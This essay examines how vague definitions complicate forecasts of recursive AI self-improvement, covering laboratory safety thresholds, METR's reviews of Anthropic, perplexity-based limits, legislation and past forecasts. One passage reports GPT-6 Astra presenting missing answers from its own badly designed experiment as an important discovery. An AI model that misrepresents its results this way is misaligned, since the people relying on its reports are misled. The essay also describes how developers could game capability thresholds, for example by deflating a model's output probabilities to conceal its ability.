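Philosophers disagree about how to treat statements whose subject doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell would have counted "the present king of France is bald" as false, while P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false because the question of his baldness doesn't arise. A sceptic about the singularity could take either view of a forecast that computing will be close to it by 2040. If there is no such point, the forecast is false on Russell's view. On Strawson's view, it is neither true nor false, and a bet on it should be void.

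A forecaster can at least estimate separately whether a runaway is possible and when it would start if it is. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that a runaway is possible, and a 70% chance that it would start by 2045 if so, should put the overall chance of one starting by then at 28%. A better model might raise the 70% to 90%, and the overall chance to 36%, without providing any evidence about r. New evidence about r would change the 40%.

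The difficulty doesn't apply to superintelligence or full RSI, which are finite achievements that people can approach even without a runaway. In the world where r is 0.7, software still becomes 32 times as efficient within five years, and AI might well surpass people at nearly all intellectual work along the way. A forecaster who means superintelligence or full RSI should say so, because the sceptic's objection would then be much weaker.

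### Uneven ability

It would be easier to tell when AI "surpasses people" if it improved at everything together. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. Members of the Lean community certified it a day after its release, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach, and an internal version of Claude then made advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics.

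That same month, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's own jobs and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

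In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about those models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and crammed too much into it, whereas a human designer had made a clean chart.

The result of zero tasks passed needs some care because Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task from the set. Fable 5.1 usually did that task acceptably in one try, and the staff now partly automate it. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will keep showing failures until no tasks are left. The tested models were also public, unlike the one that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Still, public models were already excellent at mathematics, so their weakness at ordinary office research is a real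 difference between skills.

With skills this uneven, the date on which AI surpasses people depends on the task:

| What AI had to do | When it did so |
|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | 1997 |
| Make a basic chart that Epoch AI could use, most of the time | By October 2026 |
| Help prove a conjecture that had been open since 1859 | November 2026 |
| Do any task in Epoch AI's November test to the standard of an employee | Not by November 2026 |

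Opinions about the same model vary with the standard used. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. When told to start a business, the model screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. A model can come close to Mollick's standard and still fail Epoch AI's every time, because Epoch AI asks whether it would accept the work without corrections.

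The definition of AGI has also changed. AGI originally meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. When robotics fell behind, most people in the field adopted narrower definitions. A definition that leaves out physical work is easier to meet, so it brings AGI closer even if no machine improves.

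For recursive self-improvement, the weakest necessary skill may matter most. OpenAI reports that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% at launching one and 25% at writing code to run finished models. If the outcomes were independent, agents would complete a project that needed one of each without help about 7% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that to only 9%, but doubling success at the weakest skill would raise it to 14%. Epoch AI has tested directly whether AI can automate AI research, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it can't.

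Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from the mathematics. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, when a weapon needs about 90%. The comparison is relevant to distance because nearly nine tenths of the enrichment work is done by 15%, even though 15 is only a sixth of 90. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitively tested, including making AI better at making AI.

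The main disagreement is over whether AI is like uranium in this respect. Enrichment repeats one process until it is finished. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the opposite possibility, that AI's skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest problems in those subjects and still struggle to plan a wedding. The Epoch AI results fit that possibility better, at least for work that needs judgement. They bear less on Yudkowsky's narrower claim, because much of the work of improving AI can be tested automatically.

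### When a vague word is good enough

People often get by with vague words. Nobody can name the day a person becomes middle-aged, but a doctor can usefully tell middle-aged patients to have their blood pressure checked. A 50-year-old clearly qualifies, and a 38-year-old loses little by going a year early or late.

This answers the paradox of the heap well, but the other difficulties less well. Everyone measures age in years from birth and nobody doubts that people grow old, whereas people who say the singularity is close share neither a scale nor a belief in the end point.

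Toner describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. She explains that loose terms caused less trouble when AI was far from the cloud, because pointing at it was enough to show which direction a researcher had in mind. By 2026 AI was inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others, and listeners understood the same word differently. She thinks "superintelligence" is still distant enough to be useful for pointing. Speakers can likewise use "close to the singularity" to convey that they expect enormous change within a working lifetime, which may be all a listener needs to know when choosing a degree or a research topic.

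Many decisions need only the probability of a specific event. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $20 billion if full RSI arrived before 2030. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the chance is above 5%. An official who puts it at 10% and one who puts it at 60% should both want to prepare, even if only the second would call full RSI close. If the preparations cost $8 billion, the chance would have to be above 40%, and the officials would have to work out whose estimate was right.

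When a bet or a law depends on whether we are "close to the singularity", someone has to decide whether the bet pays out or the law applies. In a borderline case, two honest judges could decide differently.

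## How have laboratories and lawmakers defined the thresholds on the way?

Leading AI companies have set thresholds in their own safety policies for how far AI can speed up or take over AI research before the company should take extra precautions. These thresholds are practical attempts to define when runaway progress is close enough to matter, though they don't mention the singularity.

### Anthropic's threshold

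Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. From March 2025 the policy had two such levels for AI research, one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and a second for one that could dramatically accelerate progress.

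The entry-level test soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Anthropic admitted that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because models clearly approached a threshold without clearly passing it. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

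Under version 3.0 of the policy, AI would reach the new threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers.

Doubling researchers' productivity is very different from doubling the pace of progress. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, making each researcher twice as productive speeds up progress only about 1.5 times, and doubling the pace requires making each researcher about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa estimated that researchers at Anthropic were about 2.5 times as productive in the spring of 2026, so if the threshold referred to productivity, the company would have passed it at about the time it corrected the wording. Anthropic made the correction on 2 April, in version 3.1. It explained that it meant the pace of progress in AI's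 overall capabilities, and called the change a clarification.

By July the reference to 2018–2024 had gone. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's models reach the threshold in either of two ways:

- Full replacement: the models could do the work of all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
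- Dramatic acceleration: Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still more acceleration.

The policy illustrates "twice the rate" with a company that, in a normal year, triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the company makes two years' gains in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

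Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk assessment, then inform the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer is Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions in METR's report.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to have better protection against theft by then, along with records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. For example, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even its own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors do not, because it thinks companies with weaker protections would then set the pace of development. It commits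 to delaying development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

The most definite consequence of crossing the threshold is an outside review. If the public version of a risk report covering such a model leaves out important information, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer a nearly complete version. The reviewer must keep confidential details secret but can otherwise publish any criticism.

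### Has Anthropic crossed it?

METR had found problems with Anthropic's reasoning before the dispute over the threshold began. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

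By August that possibility was the main issue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased and apparently more powerful model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the published report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that a true factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR used one of the leading indicators in this private version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference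 between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold.

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published its assessment that progress had roughly doubled. A day later, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted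 report.

Her reading is reasonable, though the published figures fall slightly short of the policy's test. METR found that Anthropic's index was rising 1.9 times as fast as its average rate before October 2025. The policy requires twice the fastest sustained rate, which may be higher than that average. METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The 1.9 figure also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. According to Brinsa, other assumptions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

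The policy doesn't name an index either, and the result can depend on which one is used. Todd found that Claude Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index were in line with the existing trend. He could not get a clear explanation for the difference, but his best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on high scores in Epoch AI's.

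Other evidence favours Cotra's reading. METR's overall judgement that progress had doubled took account of internal data that Anthropic removed from the public version. The policy also applies if Anthropic expects a doubling, so the company does not have to wait for a year of results. But METR cautioned that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

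In the revised wording, "the rate we'd expect" without AI could still mean either the old trend or the rate Anthropic would achieve today with its present staff and chips but no AI. On METR's central figures, progress is twice as fast as the old trend but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be today without AI, so it would meet the threshold only on the first reading.

Anthropic's August statement seems to have measured the doubling against what would have happened without AI, judging by Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But the policy separately requires AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling, which would be almost redundant if the comparison already excluded every other cause. This suggests that the policy is better read as measuring the doubling against the old trend.

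### What a doubling would require

Cotra argues that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds, because better algorithms are only one source of progress and growth in training compute did not speed up. If algorithms alone doubled the overall pace, they must have been improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, much as in the policy's own example. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

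Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows only with the square root of the researchers' work, so making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months of this, AI must make researchers about ten times as productive. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

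Her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence. It is much higher than Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, though Kwa used data from the spring, before the newest models. If Cotra's model is right but researchers are only three or four times as productive, then AI alone has not doubled the pace of progress, and either other causes contributed more than METR thought or the pace has not doubled.

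### Who gets to rule

On 5 November McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat. The company appears not to have published it by early December. On 1 December, Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* still cited the August report for the company's view that its models had not reached the threshold.

The other part of the threshold is full replacement of the research staff. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" work when it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. It was not working fully autonomously in any area the company measured, so it was probably still well short of replacing the whole staff.

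The rules for outside review are partly circular. Review is mandatory only for a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over the threshold, so a model it judged to be just under would be exempt. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review either way, and Anthropic has voluntarily invited METR in.

The terms of these voluntary reviews have varied. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had far more data and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but not what they covered. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on.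 A sceptic about the intelligence explosion complained that the assessment "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In an early framework from 2023, OpenAI warned of an AI that improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. The company feared that such rapid progress "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts.

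OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a superhuman AI research scientist or by producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as four weeks instead of 20, for several months. OpenAI committed to stop developing a Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so its later levels may differ.

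In the OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help. That comparison comes close to testing the 2025 definition of High. If their preference reflects the model's value, OpenAI had reached that level by autumn 2026. But choosing between two kinds of help is easier than estimating how much either adds, and 28 people are a small sample.

OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up in progress, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one. They differ partly because Anthropic's threshold is meant to give early warning, and OpenAI's marks the point at which development should stop.

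The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separate acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The February 2025 version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In October 2026, DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up, which would put it below this level.

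A model reaches DeepMind's automation level if it can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI, at roughly the same cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. If AI could replace a group that tunes training software, but not one that decides which new ideas to pursue, it would meet the threshold only under the first meaning.

### Limiting AI by perplexity

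On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published its own figures and called on other companies to do the same.

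Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next word of a text, and lower is better. Suppose the text continues with "on the mat", and the model had given these three words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of the inverse, 64, which is 4. A model that gave equal probability to four possible words each time would also have a perplexity of 4. A better model that gave each word in the text a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

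Perplexity is a precise measure, and it can still show small improvements after a model gets full marks on ordinary tests. But the score depends on how a model splits text into pieces, which may be whole words or parts of words. If one model treats "unbelievable" as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/64, its perplexity on the word is 64. If another splits the word into three pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, even though both models give the whole word the same probability. To compare models, companies would have to measure perplexity per character, or in some other common unit, and on the same secret text.

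Perplexity also can't show directly when AI exceeds people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time were better than people at guessing the next piece of text. Those models were far worse than people at most intellectual work. A limit based on perplexity would therefore require a separate judgement about what AI can do at a given perplexity.

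Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's own figures support his objection about capability. Perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although AI became much better at mathematics and programming. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers rather than for predicting text. A company could use it to keep making a model more capable while staying just within a limit on perplexity.

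A company gaming this limit would also, unusually, want its model to look worse. It could make the model output a probability of 50% for a word that would otherwise get 90%. The model would still choose that word and perform just as well, but its perplexity on the word would rise from 1.1 to 2. An inspector with access to the model might detect this, but one who saw only the company's figures would not.

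Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several. A sudden improvement would be a reason to test a model more thoroughly, though a lack of improvement would not show that the model was safe.

### Definitions in law

Laws in California, New York and the European Union have so far mostly let companies set these thresholds. The laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic, but the companies write much of its content.

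California's law SB 53 uses the amount of computing in training to decide which models count as advanced. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 32,000 H100 chips can do in three months at 40% of their maximum speed. A company can calculate this figure fairly exactly, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips. But computing is only an input, and as algorithms improve, a model below the threshold can do what once took a model far above it, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to ability each year.

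The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would regulate AI according to what it can do. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The precursors are meant to make the ban apply earlier, because a ban on superintelligence alone might apply only once it was too late to enforce.

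But existing AI can already have an ability that counts as an early sign of superintelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Suppose a law listed writing most of a company's code as a precursor. Claude could already do that in 2026. A stricter criterion, such as designing a better successor without human help, would exclude current systems but might leave very little time to act.

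Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which he described as AI that builds better AI. Leading companies were already doing this in 2026 in the weak sense of the term, but not the strong one. A ban that didn't specify which sense it covered would either stop most AI development at once or have no immediate effect.

Vague wording is a greater problem in a criminal law than in a company's policy, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The Supreme Court did this in 2015, in *Johnson v. United States*, to part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with previous convictions for violent crimes. A company accused of building superintelligence could argue that the law against it was too vague, unless that law specified which tests determine whether a system is superintelligent.

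The US government has made the word "superintelligence" much less useful. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* US law defines AI broadly enough to include a program that recommends films, so in official American usage superintelligence has existed for decades. A treaty, contract or forecast that depends on the US government recognising "superintelligence" would need to rule out this meaning.

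### Precision, gaming and outside checks

| Definition | Precision | How a company could game it | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | Exact factor of 2, but no fixed index or baseline | Choose an index or baseline that gives a lower ratio | Only with internal data |
| Anthropic: full replacement | Fairly clear | Keep people in a few roles and call them essential | Partly, by testing the models on research work |
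| OpenAI: High (2025) | Vague comparison with a human assistant | Word a staff survey to get the desired answer | Only with access to staff |
| OpenAI: Critical (2025) | Exact factor of 5, but "generation" is vague | Redefine what counts as a new generation | Partly, if the company releases its models promptly |
| DeepMind: acceleration (2025) | Vague, since "substantially" has no fixed value | Call a large speed-up insubstantial | Only with internal data |
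| Limit on perplexity | Exact, once the text and units are fixed | Add ability through reinforcement learning | Yes, with access to the model |
| California: computing used in training | Exact | Get more ability from the same amount of computing | Roughly, from chips and electricity |
| US government: "Super Intelligence" | Covers all AI | No reason to | Yes, but it marks no particular level of progress |

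Outsiders can most easily check computing power and perplexity, but these are poor measures of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Thresholds based directly on that speedup depend on data that companies have commercial reasons to hide. Regular access for independent reviewers would reduce this problem. It would also help if companies fixed their index and baseline in advance, because reviewers could then repeat the calculation even if the public could not see every number.

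Companies also have conflicting incentives when they report on thresholds. Admitting that it has crossed one can bring a company stricter duties and more attention from regulators, but a company selling shares may benefit if investors believe its progress is accelerating. It also has legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. The phrase "may imminently meet" in Anthropic's share filing is therefore weak evidence of how close the company was.

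None of the companies says how sure it must be that progress has sped up enough to cross its threshold. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of a doubling, but it sets no standard of proof for the doubling itself. Given METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a doubling is plausible but far from certain, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could depend on the standard of proof. Plausibility is the better standard for an early warning, since a false alarm would lead to some extra security and an outside review, while a company that waited for near certainty might not act until progress had sped up again. Anthropic took this approach in earlier cases of doubt, when it applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that a model needed them.

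## What happened when loosely worded AI forecasts came due?

The argument over whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold resembles earlier arguments about AI forecasts. When a loosely worded forecast reached its deadline, people who agreed on most of the facts could still disagree about whether it had come true. Four cases are well documented, and the wording caused a different problem in each.

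### AI writing 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it. The word "may" makes the second statement compatible with almost any outcome, though people often drop it when they repeat the statement. The first statement has a number and a deadline, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant or which code counted.

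By the autumn of 2025 the answer depended almost entirely on that choice:

| Which code counts | AI's share | Was it 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| All code, at any company | About 40% | No |
| Code that companies put into use | 20% to 25% | No |
| Code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase | About 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Perhaps |
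| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Yes |

The first two figures come from Claude, Anthropic's own model. The Information asked it how the forecast had held up, and its answer cited industry surveys and gave Anthropic's chief executive an F. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the gap between 25% and 90% is wide enough that the figures could be off by a lot without changing the conclusion.

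The other three figures are Ryan Greenblatt's estimates from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025. He counted merged code, because that is what people usually mean by the code a software engineer has written. He excluded programs that AI generated only to train other models, but included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the kind of work employees do. On that basis, he judged the forecast probably false.

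Amodei had been judging the forecast differently. In September he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, which would make the forecast wrong at the low end of the range and right at the high end. He also told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported the first answer. Greenblatt blamed Amodei rather than the journalists, and pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to make progress look fast.

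Greenblatt had called it charitable to read the forecast as being about Anthropic alone. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disagreed, arguing that AI can write more of the code in simple projects than in complex ones like building AI, so if it were writing 90% of all code, its share at Anthropic should be lower. But the estimates in the table put AI's share of merged code at Anthropic much higher than its share of the code other companies put into use.

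According to Anthropic, the share there rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. If it was still below 90% then, the forecast was at least eight months late even on the reading Greenblatt considered generous. In September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed the forecast as missed.

People also disagreed about how much it would matter if AI wrote 90% of code. Greenblatt guessed that it would make engineers less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value. One of his readers would have been surprised by anything under four times, because developers at good companies check the quality of what they merge. METR later raised the possibility that some of the extra code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Suppose people still write 100 lines, and AI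 adds 900 lines that are each worth a tenth as much. AI has then written 90% of the lines, but the value of total output has slightly less than doubled, from 100 to 190. If the extra lines are worth 5% as much, output rises by 45%, and if they are worth 20%, it almost triples. The forecast didn't specify which code the 90% was a share of, and even if it had, the percentage would have been a poor measure of how fast the work was going.

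### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, as reported in TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. The goal had a clear deadline, but its standard was a job title that could describe either a student who tidies data or a doctoral researcher who runs a project. By March 2026 OpenAI planned to build an autonomous "AI research intern" that could tackle limited research problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Unveils Roadmap to Build a Fully Automated AI Researcher*.

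On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the March summary described the plan accurately, this definition is weaker than the original goal, which required the system to work autonomously.

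Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how heavily its staff used AI. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that it also had far more computing power. These figures show how heavily OpenAI relies on agents, but as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, they don't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

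Some of the evidence was more relevant. Researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of their main channels for asking colleagues, and one team stopped holding regular sessions to help with failing experiments because so few people came. That suggests the agents' answers were good enough to use. OpenAI also found that agents were succeeding at more of the tasks researchers gave them, though people often had to step in on the longer ones.

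The definition, however, mentions tasks that take a few days. In October, a month after the announcement, agents working alone completed only 46% of tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, according to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. If success kept falling by the same proportion each time the length doubled, agents would complete about a fifth of tasks that take two to four working days without help. Whether that meets the definition depends on what "can" means. A system that succeeds once in five attempts can do the task in one sense, but few employers would say that an intern with that record can do it. But interns need help too, and the definition allows for it, so unaided success is a stricter test than the one OpenAI set.

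OpenAI's verdict is therefore defensible, but it would also have been defensible some months earlier or later. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Fortune also attributed the result to the company's own metrics. A company judging itself can reach a favourable verdict without being dishonest, because a vague standard has many reasonable interpretations and some suit the company better than others.

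To its credit, OpenAI published its methods and their limitations, and called its measurements preliminary. It warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up by as much as these figures, and argued that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its next deadline, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, has the same weakness as the first. OpenAI now describes that system as working under human supervision, whereas TechCrunch called it fully automated when reporting the original announcement.

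### Metaculus and "weakly general" AI

A forecast can fail even with detailed rules and outside judges. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put a question to the users of Metaculus that had both. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the same milestone simply AGI. Because AGI is hard to define, the question replaced it with four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. A single system had to:

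- pass a Turing test hard enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which chatbots tried to pass for human
- score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to ("The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide")
- beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
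- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system also had to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress in the game. This was to stop anyone from simply combining four specialised programs. If people disagreed about whether a system qualified, the author and two AI experts of his choice would decide by majority vote.

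In 2020 no system could pass all four tests, and it was reasonable to think that any system that could would be fairly general. AI then improved in an order few people had expected. In February 2026 the business school professor Ethan Mollick reported that AI had passed three of the tests, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the video game.

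Even that count is generous, because it uses three different models and the question requires one. The limit on SAT papers is also hard for a modern model to meet, since companies train models on much of the internet, where old exams are easy to find. A model could be far better at mathematics than any student and still break the rule. The Turing test has a similar flaw, because a judge can identify even a very intelligent machine by asking for something its company forbids and seeing it refuse.

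The video game was meant to test whether a system could learn something unfamiliar from limited experience. By September 2026, a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, had provided better evidence of that ability. In it, an AI has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, and 99.9% when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. These results don't count towards the Metaculus question, which specifies one old game that AI companies have little commercial reason to master.

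The question also can't resolve until a system passes the last test, because it requires all of them. If AI passes three tests in 2020, 2023 and 2025 and the fourth in 2029, the answer is 2029 at the earliest, even if the fourth has the least to do with what the author cared about. GPT-3 did well on Winograd sentences, one of the easier tests, without being anything like a general intelligence, so that test had stopped distinguishing between systems years before the question could resolve.

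The forecasts suggest that this happened. The median for the weak question was 2028 in late 2022 and 17 October 2027 in October 2025. In a 2026 listing of Metaculus questions, it was still open, with a median of 3 September 2027 from about 1,800 forecasters, only six weeks earlier than the year before. Over the same period, the median for a harder question about general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030. The weak date had less room to move because it was already close. But forecasters who had become much more optimistic about general AI apparently did not expect a weaker version to arrive much sooner, which makes sense if they were now predicting when someone would bother with the game.

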